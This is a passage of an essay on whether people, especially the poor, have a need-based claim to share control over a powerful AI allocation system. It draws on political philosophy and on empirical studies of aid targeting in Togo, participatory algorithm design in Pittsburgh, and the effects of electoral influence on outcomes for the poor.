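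Having power over people does not always disempower them. Bales borrows Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players have agreed to this, and the coach uses the power to develop their skills and careers. The caretaker system also benefits people, as the coach does, but they never agreed to its power over them and cannot opt out.

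Disenfranchisement in Bales's sense happens to humanity as a whole. A world run by one human dictator would not count, because a human would still be shaping events. If A has spent her life under such a dictator, the caretaker system takes much influence from him and none from her. Bales distinguishes a cruel dictator's loss of control from the loss of democratic control, and he mostly leaves aside how bad each form of disempowerment would be. For A to have a complaint of her own about disenfranchisement, she would have to lose something when human strangers stop making the decisions. Perhaps she loses the chance that she or her children might one day join them.

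### Equal standing

A well-fed servant may still object to being a servant. Relational egalitarians such as Anderson and Kolodny take this objection seriously. *Power and Equality* (Viehoff 2019) quotes some of Kolodny's examples of what they oppose, including the servant's place below the lord of the manor and the plebeian's below the patrician. This objection is easier to state in terms of need than Pettit's, because Braybrooke's list of needs already includes social acceptance and recognition.

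Viehoff is sympathetic, but he doubts that equal standing requires equal power. He imagines a society in which doctors on duty may park where others may not, and everyone must make way when a doctor's light is flashing. In another society, lords have the same privileges for their carriages. Viehoff argues that only the lords' privileges make them superiors, because the two societies justify the privileges differently. People accept the doctors' privileges because they serve everyone's interests, counted equally, but grant the lords theirs because they think lords matter more.

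Friendship is stricter, because equality between friends does require equal power. If one friend always chooses where to go on holiday because she pays, or because she thinks she has better taste, the two are not relating as friends should. But Viehoff thinks the ideals of friendship may not apply to a large political community.

On the doctor's model, a small team could control a powerful AI system and still be everyone's equals, as long as their society justified the arrangement by giving everyone's interests equal weight. Ingham (2021), in *Representative Democracy and Social Equality*, thinks Viehoff's condition is too weak. Officials chosen by examination, or voters who had to pass a competence test, could meet it, but Ingham believes that such regimes undermine social equality however egalitarian the rulers' motives are. He proposes that people need equal *arbitrary* power, meaning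 power to influence decisions according to their idiosyncratic preferences. Elected representatives have more power than other citizens, but a democracy does not have to give them more arbitrary power.

Ingham also shows why a choice between rulers is not enough to make someone their equal. A slave's owner dies, and his will lets the slave pick the next owner from a list of candidates. The slave and the man he picks are still not equals. In the same way, choosing which company's AI system would run her town would not make A the equal of the companies' owners if each owner could direct his system as he pleased.

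These arguments count heavily against B controlling an AI system alone. They are much weaker against the caretaker system, under which no person has more arbitrary power than any other. Kolodny's demand for an equal say doesn't rule that system out, because it applies only where somebody has a say. To extend the objection to the caretaker system, one would have to add that people can be inferior to a machine as a servant is to a lord. Sparrow's comparison with pets suggests that they can, but on Viehoff's account, people's standing depends on how their society justifies its arrangements. If everyone regards the system as equipment, like a dam or a power grid, it is hard to see whom they would be inferior to.

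### Who decides and who is owed reasons

The philosopher Rainer Forst argues that theories of justice pay too much attention to who receives what and too little to who decides. On his view, a woman who gets perfect rations under rules she had no part in making still has a complaint.

Forst's complaint applies to the caretaker system more directly than the argument from equal standing does, but it is hard to classify as a claim of need, because A would have the same complaint if she needed nothing. Whether the claim rests on need or justice affects what could make up for having no say. If control is one need among others, a large enough gain in health or safety might outweigh its absence, as it does in the worked example when c is small. But if people have a claim of justice to take part in making the rules, extra food would not satisfy that claim.

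In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling make a related argument about AI alignment. They consider two common proposals incomplete: that AI should follow human intentions, and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They also object that neither proposal takes seriously the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects. In a talk on this work, Gabriel (2025) again looked to fair processes for the principles that AI should follow. By that standard, even a system that fed people well would not be properly aligned if its developers had simply chosen its principles themselves.

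People can be owed a justification without having control. A court owes the losing side its reasons, but does not let that side write the judgment. A process might be fair because it used a veil of ignorance or chose representatives at random, even if someone affected by the system took no part in it. Gabriel and Keeling's view therefore supports at least a claim to reasons that people with different values could accept, and quite possibly a claim to some role in choosing a system's principles. It does not obviously support a continuing vote on how the system applies them.

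The poor would also have no stronger claim to justification than anyone else. In an essay published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Gabriel argues that AI systems deployed in certain public settings must be publicly justifiable, support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes. He mentions the worst-off when discussing outcomes, where he thinks they require particular attention.

### Experiments on the value of deciding

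If control were a need, people would presumably give up something to have it, and economists have tried to measure how much. People usually want to decide because they expect a better result, so an experimenter has to separate the value of deciding from the value of the result. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a method for doing this and found that a large majority of their participants valued the right to decide beyond any benefit they got from using it.

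Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, used a quiz. Their 2012 working paper describes the procedure. Each participant, usually a student at the University of Delaware, had an anonymous partner. She saw ten questions that she would answer later and ten that her partner would answer. She looked at each for fifteen seconds and estimated the chance of a correct answer. She then made ten choices, each between two bets. One paid $20 if she answered a particular question correctly, and the other paid $20 if her partner answered a different one correctly. The screen showed her estimates again, so if she cared only about money, she could just pick the bet with the higher one. If she gave herself a 60 per cent chance and her partner 65 per cent, betting on herself would lower her expected winnings by a dollar.

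If participants had wanted only to maximise their expected earnings, their stated beliefs would have led them to bet on themselves in 56.4 per cent of decisions. They actually did so in 64.9 per cent. Overconfidence cannot explain this difference, because the comparison already uses their own estimates. On average, they were willing to give up between 8 and 15 per cent of their expected earnings from the bets to control their own pay, which the working paper puts at between $0.62 and $1.19.

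Individuals varied a good deal around these averages. In the working paper, the most common premium was zero, just over a quarter of participants had a positive one, and some would pay to avoid control. Control could still be a universal need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a general need from a need that someone has at the moment. Someone who has just slept well needs sleep in general but not at that moment. Likewise, students who run their own lives outside the laboratory may have no unmet need for control when they enter it.

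The experiment does not justify using 8 to 15 per cent as an estimate of c, although most of that range lies above the limit of 8.3 in the worked example. Paying a dollar for something shows that a person wants it, but not that going without it would harm her, which was Frankfurt's question. A dollar also means less to a student with a meal waiting than to someone who has not eaten.

The control in the quiz was also quite unlike political control. Whichever bet a participant picked, the choice was hers, so she was paying to make her income depend on her own performance. In a country of fifty million voters, her income will almost never depend on how she votes, though her vote gives her some power over other voters' incomes. Political decisions also nearly always involve conflicts of interest, which the partners in the quiz did not have.

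*Don't patronize me!* cites Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's finding that people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted much better than they did unless they could have some small effect on the result. If this carries over to powerful AI, people may want some influence without wanting very much. But wanting to adjust a forecast, as participants in such studies do, is very different from needing a say in how a society is run.

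The laboratory evidence therefore makes it more believable that people value control over their own affairs for its own sake, but it does little to show whether they need a share of control over institutions.

### Control over one's own life and control over the system

A follower of Arneson could accept that autonomy is a need and still deny that people have a claim to a vote on what an AI system does for everyone. He could say that autonomy means choosing one's own work, friends, religion and medical treatment. Such a vote is mostly power over other people, and Arneson holds that only good results can justify that power.

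Arithmetic supports his case. If eight billion people share control over a system equally, A's share is one eight-billionth. That adds almost nothing to her control over her own life, whereas a firm right to refuse the system's help, or to keep her farm, adds a lot. Philosophers who write about needs distinguish a need from its *satisfiers*, the particular things that meet it. Everyone may need recreation, for example, but one person can meet that need with music while another can meet it only with mountain walks. If the need is autonomy, protected personal choices seem to satisfy it better than a vote does.

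The best reply is that people make personal choices among options that someone else has set. A may be free to farm, but the system decides where the water goes and whether there is a market for her maize. Her private freedom covers less as the system decides more. Pettit would add that she has this freedom only because whoever defines her rights has chosen to grant it, and that she remains dependent on them unless people can hold them to it.

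This reply shows that personal autonomy needs protection from whoever runs the system, but not that A's tiny share of control gives her that protection by itself. If she is protected, it is because she and millions of others together can stop anyone from ruling them at will. Her vote gives her membership in that group, which may well be valuable but is a different good from autonomy over her own life. So the argument from autonomy mainly supports personal rights, and the case for political control has to rest on preventing domination, on equal standing or on Forst's claim about justice.

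### When food comes first

If control is a need, it is seldom the most urgent one. A woman who has not eaten for two days would probably trade her vote for a sack of rice, and it would be odd to call that a mistake.

People may need control even if they would trade it for something else. Someone dying of thirst will choose water over food, but she still needs food. People can also lose something in a bargain they accept. Pettit mentions that a foreigner might agree to become a slave in return for being taken to live in ancient Rome. He lost his freedom even though he got something he wanted more.

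But there is a limit to what the need for control can justify. Suppose that A must choose between staying at 10 with a vote and going to 100 − c without one, where c is the harm to her of having no say. If c is less than 90, she is better off without the vote, and insisting that she keep it because control is a basic human need would be against her interests.

A bargain made in a famine might also last as long as the AI system does, even after the hunger has passed. One could give her food now and a say later, but a promise of later power raises the commitment problem again. The argument that food comes first is also weakest where AI has made food plentiful. If feeding everyone takes 4 per cent of a system's output, people rarely have to go hungry in order to have a say, so their need for food rarely justifies letting others keep all the control.

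### A minimum or an equal share

If anyone has this need, everyone does. Doyal and Gough's basic needs are preconditions for taking part in any form of life, including a rich person's. B could be a billionaire and still suffer domination under a system he cannot influence. Although A's poverty makes her need for food greater than B's, her need to be free of domination is no greater than his.

Pettit argues against giving anyone more control over the state than others have. He says that anyone who sought more would be seeking a position to dominate others in the way she wants the state not to be able to dominate her. On his account, giving the poor heavier votes would therefore need some other justification, such as their greater stakes or their lack of influence elsewhere.

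The arguments differ on whether each person's share of control should be equal or just large enough. A claim based on need ends once a person has enough control to escape serious harm, so it supports a minimum for everyone but allows some people to have more. Pettit and Ingham also require a kind of equality, because they think one person's greater unchecked power makes another his inferior or subject.

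A minimum can still give some people priority. If B can already influence the company that runs an AI system and A has no influence at all, A is below the minimum and B is not, so A's claim to more control comes before any claim of B's. But this priority goes to people without power, who are often but not always poor. A wealthy dissident whose government has barred him from politics would have the same claim as a destitute farmer with no vote.

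Poor people may also need more help to use an equal share. Braybrooke's account covers whatever a person must have to fill the role of citizen, which can be much more for some people than for others. A woman who cannot read, works fourteen hours a day and lives a long way from a polling station needs schooling, time and transport before an equal vote is worth much to her. Her need then gives her a larger claim to those things, but not to a second vote.

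## Who can tell what people need

Meeting people's needs requires finding out what they are. In the worked example, A does better under the AI system than under equal control only if the system spends her units mostly on the right things. So even someone who cares only about outcomes has to ask whether a system can identify what A lacks when she takes no part in its decisions. If it cannot, her knowledge of her own needs gives her a claim to take part, even if everyone in charge wishes her well.

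### Why outsiders get needs wrong

The philosopher James Griffin imagined a group of scholars who could have either exercise equipment or an extension to their library, and who preferred the extension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the equipment meets a need because it protects their health, while the extension serves an aim that only scholars have. Griffin thought it would be odd to say that anyone was obliged to give them the equipment instead. He thought they should judge for themselves how to weigh their needs against the other things that make their lives go well.

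This is a good case against *paternalism*, overriding people's choices for their own good. But it supports only modest control. A benefactor who knew the scholars well could order the library without asking them, and one who didn't could give them money and let them choose. Somebody else would still decide who gets the money and how much.

Outsiders can also know what everyone needs in general without knowing what would meet the need in a particular place. Everyone needs protection from environmental hazards, but an Inuit family needs different precautions from a family that lives among malarial mosquitoes. An outsider can learn about regional differences from a map, but differences between neighbours are harder to see. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) models what a person can do or be as the result of her resources, her own characteristics and the society she lives in.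 A two-storey house that is safe for someone with strong legs may stop being safe as she grows old, but a system that used only property records would still count her as well housed.

London and Heidari argue that AI assists a person only if it helps her advance the plans that matter to her. Help that makes up for a deficit without advancing those plans can become unjustified paternalism. A system therefore needs information about her plans as well as her condition, and she is usually the best source on her plans.

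Amartya Sen went further in *Development as Freedom* (1999), arguing that people form their idea of what they need partly through public discussion, so a surveyor cannot find some needs until people have talked to each other. For example, he attributed the fall in birth rates in the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu partly to public debate about how frequent childbearing affects young women. If Sen is right, an AI system could know each person's present opinions perfectly and still miss what she would come to think after talking with her neighbours. It would still identify her need for water, which does not depend on discussion. Discussion requires free speech and the freedom to meet more obviously than it requires a vote on what the system does.

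In her 1989 essay *Talking about Needs*, the political theorist Nancy Fraser asked who has the authority to interpret needs. Nearly everyone agrees that homeless people need shelter, but that could mean permission to sleep undisturbed beside a warm air vent, a bed in a hostel, or a permanent home. Fraser thought political conflict over needs was largely about such interpretations, and that welfare experts tended to turn people's demands into cases for officials to process. An AI developer who decided that "shelter" meant a hostel bed could measure the need for shelter very accurately by that definition, but the error rate would not reflect that some homeless people wanted permanent homes.

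### Needs that people do not recognise

A person can need something without knowing it. Young children often refuse the food they need, and a man with dangerously high blood pressure may feel well and not know he needs treatment. Needs are partly a matter of medical and economic fact, and a doctor may know more about a patient's medical needs than the patient does.

Poverty can make this worse. People sometimes lower their wants to fit what they can get, and philosophers call these *adaptive preferences*. Jon Elster discussed them in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen cited a survey of an area near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows.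 Sen saw no reason to think the widows were healthier, since Indian widows tended to get less food and medical attention than other people.

If a system had allocated doctors by asking people how they felt, nearly all the doctors would have gone to the widowers. Voting might not have corrected this, because a widow who does not think of herself as ill has no reason to vote for a clinic. So adaptive preferences are a reason not to rely on votes or surveys to reveal needs.

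They do not show that outsiders should simply decide. Anyone who dislikes a poor person's choice can call it adaptive, so the charge needs evidence. A medical examination would supply it for the widows. Griffin's scholars know what exercise does for them and could have had the equipment, so their choice looks informed. People can also take part in a decision without each person's report about herself settling it. A widow could sit on a health committee with a doctor and learn from the results, while the doctor learned from her why women in her village stay away from the clinic.

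### Choosing aid recipients by phone data in Togo

In 2020, pandemic lockdowns stopped many people in Togo from working, and the government had to find poor people quickly with very little information. The most recent census, from 2011, contained nothing about household wealth. The government launched Novissi, a programme that sent eligible people about $10 every two weeks through their mobile phones. It started with informal workers in and around the capital. When it expanded to the countryside with the charity GiveDirectly, it had enough money for 29 per cent of the people registered in the eligible areas.

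Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe how they helped choose those people. They first used satellite-based wealth estimates to identify the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest districts. They then surveyed 8,915 mobile subscribers in poor rural areas by telephone, estimated how poor each one was, and matched the estimates to records of phone use, such as when and where people made calls and how much mobile money they moved. A machine-learning model learned which patterns of phone use went with poverty, then scored millions of subscribers who hadn't been surveyed. The programme paid subscribers in the 100 eligible cantons if their scores were low enough.

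The government set the aim of reaching the poorest phone users in the poorest places, and the researchers designed the method. Villagers supplied information by answering questions and using their phones, but had no part in setting the rule.

The researchers compared several rules by how many of the truly poor each would reach if it could select 29 per cent of people.

| Rule for choosing recipients | Found per 100 poor people, rural programme | Found per 100 poor people, simulated national programme |
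|---|---|---|
| Informal workers, as at first | 22 | 24 |
| Random choice | 30 | 29 |
| Poorest cantons | 33 | 48 |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 39 | 45 |
| Poorest occupations | 41 | 52 |
| Phone data with machine learning | 47 | 50 |
| Detailed household questionnaire | Not available | 63 |

In the rural programme, the phone method worked better than every other rule the government could have used, but it missed 53 of every 100 poor people. In the national simulation, paying farm workers did slightly better than the phone method. The detailed questionnaire did best, but Togo had no up-to-date register of households and no time to build one.

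The first row also illustrates Fraser's point. The original rule was worse than chance at finding the poorest people, but the government had designed it to find people the lockdown had put out of work. Whether it was a bad rule depends on whether "need" means a sudden loss of income or long-term poverty.

Even the count of "truly poor" people in the rural programme is an estimate. The telephone survey could not collect full spending data, so the researchers predicted spending from assets and family details. Their formula explained about 48 per cent of the variation in spending across the country, and a version built for rural areas explained only 17 per cent of the variation there. So the figure of 47 measures how closely two estimates of poverty agreed.

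Rough knowledge was still useful. Aiken and colleagues also scored the rules with a concave function of consumption, which works much like f in the priority view. Dividing the $4 million budget equally among 154,238 registrants would have given each about $26. Every targeting rule scored higher than this equal split, as long as officials chose the number of recipients and the size of the payments well. This gives some support to defenders of outcome claims, because the poor did better under an imperfect rule they had not made than they would have with equal shares.

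Many people missed out for reasons unrelated to the model. In rural Togo, 33 per cent of women owned a phone, compared with 71 per cent of men. Only about 40 per cent of eligible people tried to register, and 72 per cent of those succeeded, after four attempts on average. These obstacles and the model's errors overlap in practice, but if they were independent, about 14 of every 100 poor voters in the eligible cantons would have received payments. Officials already knew that many people had no phone, and chose digital payments to avoid spreading the virus and to move quickly, so a warning from villagers about the phones would not have met this need.

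### What later studies found

After the programme began, Kahn, Pere and colleagues (2024) interviewed 124 people in rural Togo for *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy*, and asked 32 of them specifically about privacy. Experts who write about phone data tend to worry about surveillance and the concentration of power, but the villagers talked mainly about shame, jealousy and autonomy. A designer who had read only the experts might have guarded against surveillance and overlooked whether neighbours could find out who received money, which matters in a village.

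The same interviews show why asking people is not always enough. In the first round, villagers could talk at length about Novissi but struggled with questions about phone records because they did not know what the records contained. Some thought the phone companies stored the content of their calls. Kahn and colleagues had to make pictures to explain the data before people could give useful answers. People in need knew things the experts had missed, but could not apply that knowledge to the system without the experts' help.

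*Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) tested which kinds of need phone data can reveal, using models trained in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. The correlation between predicted and actual values ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 for asset ownership and from 0.04 to 0.17 for food security, and was close to zero for income. The models are much better at finding people who have owned little for a long time than at finding people who are short of food now. A family whose harvest failed last month might look no different in the phone records, although everyone in the village would know.

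Models also go out of date. In Togo, when the model or phone records were about 18 months old, the phone method lost nearly all the accuracy it had gained over choosing by district. Models do better when researchers add what people report about themselves. *Poverty Mapping*, a 2026 survey of the field, describes a programme for extremely poor households in which phone data scored 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and information about household assets scored 0.73. Combining phone data with survey answers raised the score to 0.78.

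### Letting a community set the rule in Pittsburgh

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and canteens and sends it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its staff used to match each donation to an organisation themselves, sometimes more than a hundred times a day, and they often chose the ones they remembered. As a result, 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations.

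In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues had 23 participants design a rule for matching donated food to recipients: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteer drivers and six donors. Each participant saw pairs of possible recipients that differed in things like the local poverty rate, the driving time and the date of the last donation, and chose which should get the food. A program learned a model of each person's priorities from 40 to 50 of these choices. Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand and pick whichever of the two represented them better.

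For each new donation, every model then ranks all the possible recipients. If there are ten, a model's first choice gets nine points, its second eight, and so on down to zero. The recipient with the most points across all the models comes first. This voting method is called the *Borda rule*.

The votes did not all count equally. Participants proposed how much weight each group should have, and the researchers averaged their answers.

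| Group | Share of votes | Participants | Votes per participant, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46% | 3 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 24% | 8 | 3 |
| Volunteers | 19% | 6 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 11% | 6 | 1.8 |

One staff member therefore had about five times the weight of someone from a food pantry. Nearly everyone gave the staff the most weight because the staff knew the whole operation. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, who want people with more at stake to have more power, would presumably have given more weight to those who depend on the food.

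Lee and colleagues tested the rule on records of 1,760 past donations. Under the rule, the half of the organisations that received least would have got about 20 per cent of the donations instead of 5 per cent. The median poverty rate in the areas served would have risen from 18.3 to 21.6 per cent, and the median trip would have fallen from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

These are good results for the people who eat the food, but participation may explain little of the improvement. Lee and colleagues compared the new rule with the decisions of overworked staff who relied on memory, not with a rule that the staff or the researchers had written alone. All the groups favoured organisations in greater need, so a rule written by any one of them might have produced much of the same improvement. The figures also come from a simulation, and the charity had not yet put the rule into use.

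There is better evidence that the exercise corrected mistaken beliefs. The staff had assumed drivers cared most about short trips, but some drivers gave just as much weight to need. One staff member began to wonder whether she had been listening only to people who complained. The staff gave more weight to driving time than the other groups did. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

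The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. When one staff member wrote general rules, she favoured poor areas. When she compared pairs of organisations, she thought about daily operations and put driving time first. She eventually chose the model based on her comparisons as more realistic. A system that inferred her priorities from only one of these exercises could have captured her answers accurately but missed much of what she thought. This fits Sen's claim that people work out their priorities partly by discussing and comparing them.

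The people who ate the food did not help design the rule. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally didn't know where the food came from, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff from the recipient organisations spoke for them, much as a trustee would. One of the eight worked at an animal shelter. So although far more people helped shape the rule in Pittsburgh than in Togo, neither case tests whether a rule improves when the people in greatest need help write it.

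### What language models can infer

Language models might do better than phone records because they have learned from what huge numbers of people have written about their lives. But poor people have written less of that text, and other people have written a good deal about them.

In a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson tested whether language models could stand in for human participants. They compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. When a model answered as a member of a group, its answers tended to resemble what outsiders say about that group more than what members say about themselves. The models also made members of a group sound too much alike. Wang and colleagues trace the first problem to training on online text, which seldom records who wrote it, and the second to training that rewards a model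 for producing the most likely answer, which hides differences within a group.

The study tested models that are now old, and newer ones may do better. The groups also differed in traits such as race and gender, so the study bears only indirectly on poverty. Still, the error it describes would be serious in a system that allocated aid, because the system would act on what better-off people believe the poor need.

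A language model, though, can ask people what they need instead of guessing. A system that could interview every adult in Togo in their own language would remove some of the obstacles that Kahn and colleagues met, and it could explain phone records to someone who cannot read. It could also get around some adaptive preferences by asking a widow how many meals she ate yesterday instead of how she feels. People without phones would still be left out, and millions of private conversations with a machine are not the public discussion Sen had in mind. But as AI gets better at asking, the argument that people must share control of a system for it to learn what they need gets weaker.

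### Being asked and having a vote

People can supply information about their needs without having any power over how others use it. Lee and colleagues distinguish *mediated* participation, in which an organisation collects people's views and keeps full control of the design, from *direct* participation, in which those views go straight into the algorithm. Their project used both. The factors in the rule, such as income and access to food, came from earlier interviews about fair allocation by Lee, Kim and Lizarondo. Those interviews included some of the people who ate the food, as clients of the recipient organisations, but the researchers gave them no vote. The food pantries' staff did vote, but their votes produced only advice, because the program shows a staff member the top twelve recipients and she makes the final choice.

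Contributing to a system is also different from controlling it. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes AI systems built from many contributors' components, and argues that contributors have a legitimate claim on how people use the result. It acknowledges that the researchers assembled and ran the systems centrally, with no collective governance. A claim based on contribution would also do little for the worst-off, who have the least time and equipment to contribute.

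In the worked example, A could gain 36 units from being asked what she lacks, even without a vote. If the system wastes half the value of her 90 units, she ends at 55, less than the 60 she gets under equal control. If it asks her and the waste falls to a tenth, she ends at 91. If nobody acts on her answers, she stays at 55.

Her knowledge therefore supports a claim to be asked, and to correct mistakes in the system's records about her. In Togo, for instance, it would support a right to challenge a poverty score. It doesn't support a vote on how the system treats people whose lives she knows nothing about.

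Asking people what they need may not stay useful for long if they have no power over what happens next. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without tangible results can cause "participation fatigue". If A has described her leaking roof in four surveys and nobody has fixed it, she may not bother with a fifth, and the system will then have less information about her than before. A vote would also give the people in charge a reason to act on what she has already told them.

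## Evidence on whether political influence improves outcomes for the poor

If votes give governments a reason to help the people who cast them, governments would be expected to spend more on what poor people need once poor people can vote. This is hard to test because a government that extends the vote may have been planning to build clinics anyway. The most convincing studies examine cases in which some people gained influence earlier than others for reasons largely unrelated to how the poor were faring.

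### Voting machines in Brazil

Until the mid-1990s, Brazilians voted for a state legislator by writing a name or a five-digit number on a paper ballot. About 23 per cent of adults could not read or write a simple note, and a voter in the state of São Paulo in 1998 had to choose from 1,265 candidates for the state legislature alone. Many ballots were blank or invalid. To speed up counting, the electoral authority then introduced a machine with a telephone-style keypad, which showed the candidate's photograph and warned voters if the number they typed matched no candidate. Invalid votes fell, which the machine's head designer called "a surprise".

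Brazil had too few electronic voting machines for its 1998 election, so towns with more than 40,500 registered voters got them and smaller towns kept paper. Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, compared towns just above and just below this line, which were alike in income, schooling and much else. Valid votes were 78 per cent of turnout just below the line and about 12 percentage points higher just above it. No such jump appeared in 1994, when every town used paper, or in 2002, when every town used machines. The machines added 14.7 points in towns with more illiteracy and 9.2 in towns with less, so they probably helped people who read poorly most. Turnout did not change, so the additional valid votes came from people who were already going to the polls but whose votes had not counted.

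Fujiwara compared states to find out whether policy changed too. States whose voters lived mostly in large towns gained most of their new valid votes in 1998, while states of small towns gained most of theirs in 2002. Health spending also rose earlier in the large-town states. Fujiwara estimates that a complete switch from paper to machines raised health care's share of a state's budget by 3.4 percentage points over eight years, an increase of about a third. This mattered most to poor Brazilians, since richer ones often use private doctors. Among mothers who had not finished primary school, the share of babies born underweight fell by about half a percentage point, from an average of 7.7 per cent. The share of these mothers with more than seven prenatal visits rose by 7 points, although that estimate is imprecise. More educated mothers saw no such changes.

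The comparison of towns is very strong evidence about votes. The evidence about health is weaker, because it comes from only 27 states and depends on nothing else having raised health spending in the same places at the same times. Total spending did not rise, and the extra money for health seems to have come from a budget line for administration and planning, which might have been waste or included projects that poor people used. *Free or fair elections?* adds that the machines prevented officials from inventing votes during the count but made voting twice more attractive. Some of the change in policy may therefore have come from more honest counting.

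Everyone in this case already had the legal right to vote. A share of control over AI could do people just as little good if they had to read a technical document to use it.

### Women's suffrage and child deaths

American states gave women the vote at different times between 1869 and 1920. The economist Grant Miller used these dates in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008). He found that legislators began to vote differently straight after suffrage laws passed, and that local spending on public health rose sharply. Fujiwara, citing Miller, reports that health-related spending grew by 36 per cent within a year and by 81 per cent after five. The money paid for campaigners to go from door to door teaching hygiene. Child mortality fell by 8 to 15 per cent, or about 20,000 fewer deaths a year nationwide.

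States chose when to let women vote, so a state already turning towards reform might have passed suffrage laws and health budgets for the same reason. The sudden changes just after the suffrage laws make this explanation less likely. The size of the effect also depended partly on timing, because scientists had recently learned how bacteria spread disease, and cheap measures such as boiling milk could save many lives. The same votes might have achieved much less fifty years earlier.

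The new voters were women, both rich and poor, but the lives saved were those of children, who could not vote. So Miller's result supports the idea that someone must hold influence on behalf of people in need, but not that those people must hold it themselves.

The choice of trustee may matter a good deal. The economist Na'ama Shenhav and her team studied children who grew up around the time of women's suffrage, as reported in The Dartmouth (2018). White children in the South went on to earn 34 per cent more, but black children saw no comparable gain. Southern states kept most black women from voting for decades after 1920, and white women's votes evidently did not bring black children the same benefits.

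### Reserved seats in India

People can also gain influence when members of their own group hold office. India's constitution reserves seats in each state legislature for the scheduled castes and scheduled tribes, two officially listed groups with poverty rates about one and a half times those of other Indians. Only members of the group a seat is reserved for may stand for it, but all voters in the district can vote. Without the rule, the two groups would have had almost no legislators. In 1967 they held 12 of the 2,723 unreserved state seats.

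A group's reserved seats must be proportional to its share of the state's population, but officials update them only at the first election after new census figures arrive. A state's tribal population could therefore grow for years before the state gained another tribal seat. Pande (2002), in *Can Mandated Political Representation Increase Policy Influence for Disadvantaged Minorities?*, used this delay to separate the effect of having more tribal legislators from the effect of having more tribal voters. She studied 16 states from 1960 to 1992.

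When the scheduled castes' share of seats rose by one percentage point, the share of government jobs set aside for scheduled castes and scheduled tribes rose by about half a point. More seats for the scheduled tribes did not affect these job quotas, but spending on tribal welfare programmes rose roughly one for one with those seats. Pande thinks the groups wanted different things. The scheduled castes were better educated and lived scattered across each state, so jobs suited them, while a housing scheme could reach many tribal families in one place.

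Total spending did not rise with these gains, and each extra percentage point of seats for either group lowered education's share of the budget by a little under 0.4 points. Since poor children depend on state schools, the worst-off may have lost some of what they gained. A reserved government job is also worth more to a graduate from a scheduled caste than to a labourer who cannot read. In the same 16 states between 1960 and 2000, more seats for tribes went with lower overall poverty, but more seats for castes did not.

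About a quarter of India's legislators hold reserved seats, so they could not have passed anything alone. Pande gives two conditions under which a minority of seats can change policy. Parties must be unable to bind their candidates to a programme before the election, because otherwise the candidate's identity makes no difference. Bargaining in the legislature must also give every group some weight, because otherwise the majority could ignore the rest. A representative of the poor on the board of an AI company would get little done if the company's owners could dictate how she voted, or if the other members never needed her support.

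Women's share of seats may matter too. *Increases In Women's Political Representation Associated With Reductions In Child Mortality* (Hessel, González Jaramillo and colleagues, 2020) followed 3,167 Brazilian municipalities from 2000 to 2015. Deaths among children under five fell when a municipality elected a woman as mayor, and when women's share of the state or federal legislature reached 20 per cent. These are associations, and voters who came to favour women candidates may also have come to favour clinics, which could explain some of the fall.

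### Village projects in Sierra Leone

Many aid agencies give villagers a more direct say by letting them decide how to spend a grant. In *Reshaping Institutions* (2012), Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel tested one such programme in Sierra Leone, where chiefs and older men made most village decisions. Villages chosen by lottery received money and long visits from facilitators, who required women and young people to join in the planning. The researchers wrote down which effects they would test before analysing the data, so they could not pick favourable results afterwards.

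The villages in the programme ended up with better public facilities and more economic activity than the others. The researchers then gave all the villages new decisions to make, such as which of two gifts to accept, and observed how they decided. Women and young people were no more likely to speak or to affect the choice in villages that had been through the programme than in those that had not.

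This is strong evidence that taking part in a few supervised decisions does not give people lasting power over those who held power before. It does not show that such power would be useless, because the women never acquired it. It also does not show whether letting villagers choose the projects made the money do more good, because the villages in the programme got both money and a say, and the others got neither.

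### Comparisons between countries

Most research compares whole countries, and the results have been much less clear. Ross (2006), in *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?*, challenged many studies that had found that the poor live better in democracies. He measured deaths of infants and young children, because these deaths are concentrated among the poorest families and nearly every country records them. In 44 countries that became democratic between 1970 and 1999, infant mortality fell by 10.7 per cent in the five years before the change and by 7.4 per cent in the five years after it.

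Ross argued that earlier researchers had left out many of the most successful dictatorships. Poor dictatorships that need loans must report statistics to lenders such as the International Monetary Fund, but richer ones can withhold theirs. Researchers usually excluded countries with missing figures.

| | 54 autocracies with fuller data | 26 autocracies with large gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person, 2000 | $3,198 | $5,984 |
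| Child mortality rate, 1970 | 206 | 161 |
| Child mortality rate, 2000 | 125 | 85 |
| Fall in child mortality | 39% | 47% |

Ross estimated the missing values statistically and included all 168 countries with more than 200,000 people. He also compared each country with its own past and allowed for the worldwide spread of cheap medical treatment. His main measure of democracy had a statistically significant effect in one of 15 tests, about what would be expected by chance. In that test, a change from complete autocracy to complete democracy lowered child mortality by about 0.2 deaths per thousand a year, when the average country's rate was already falling by about 2.

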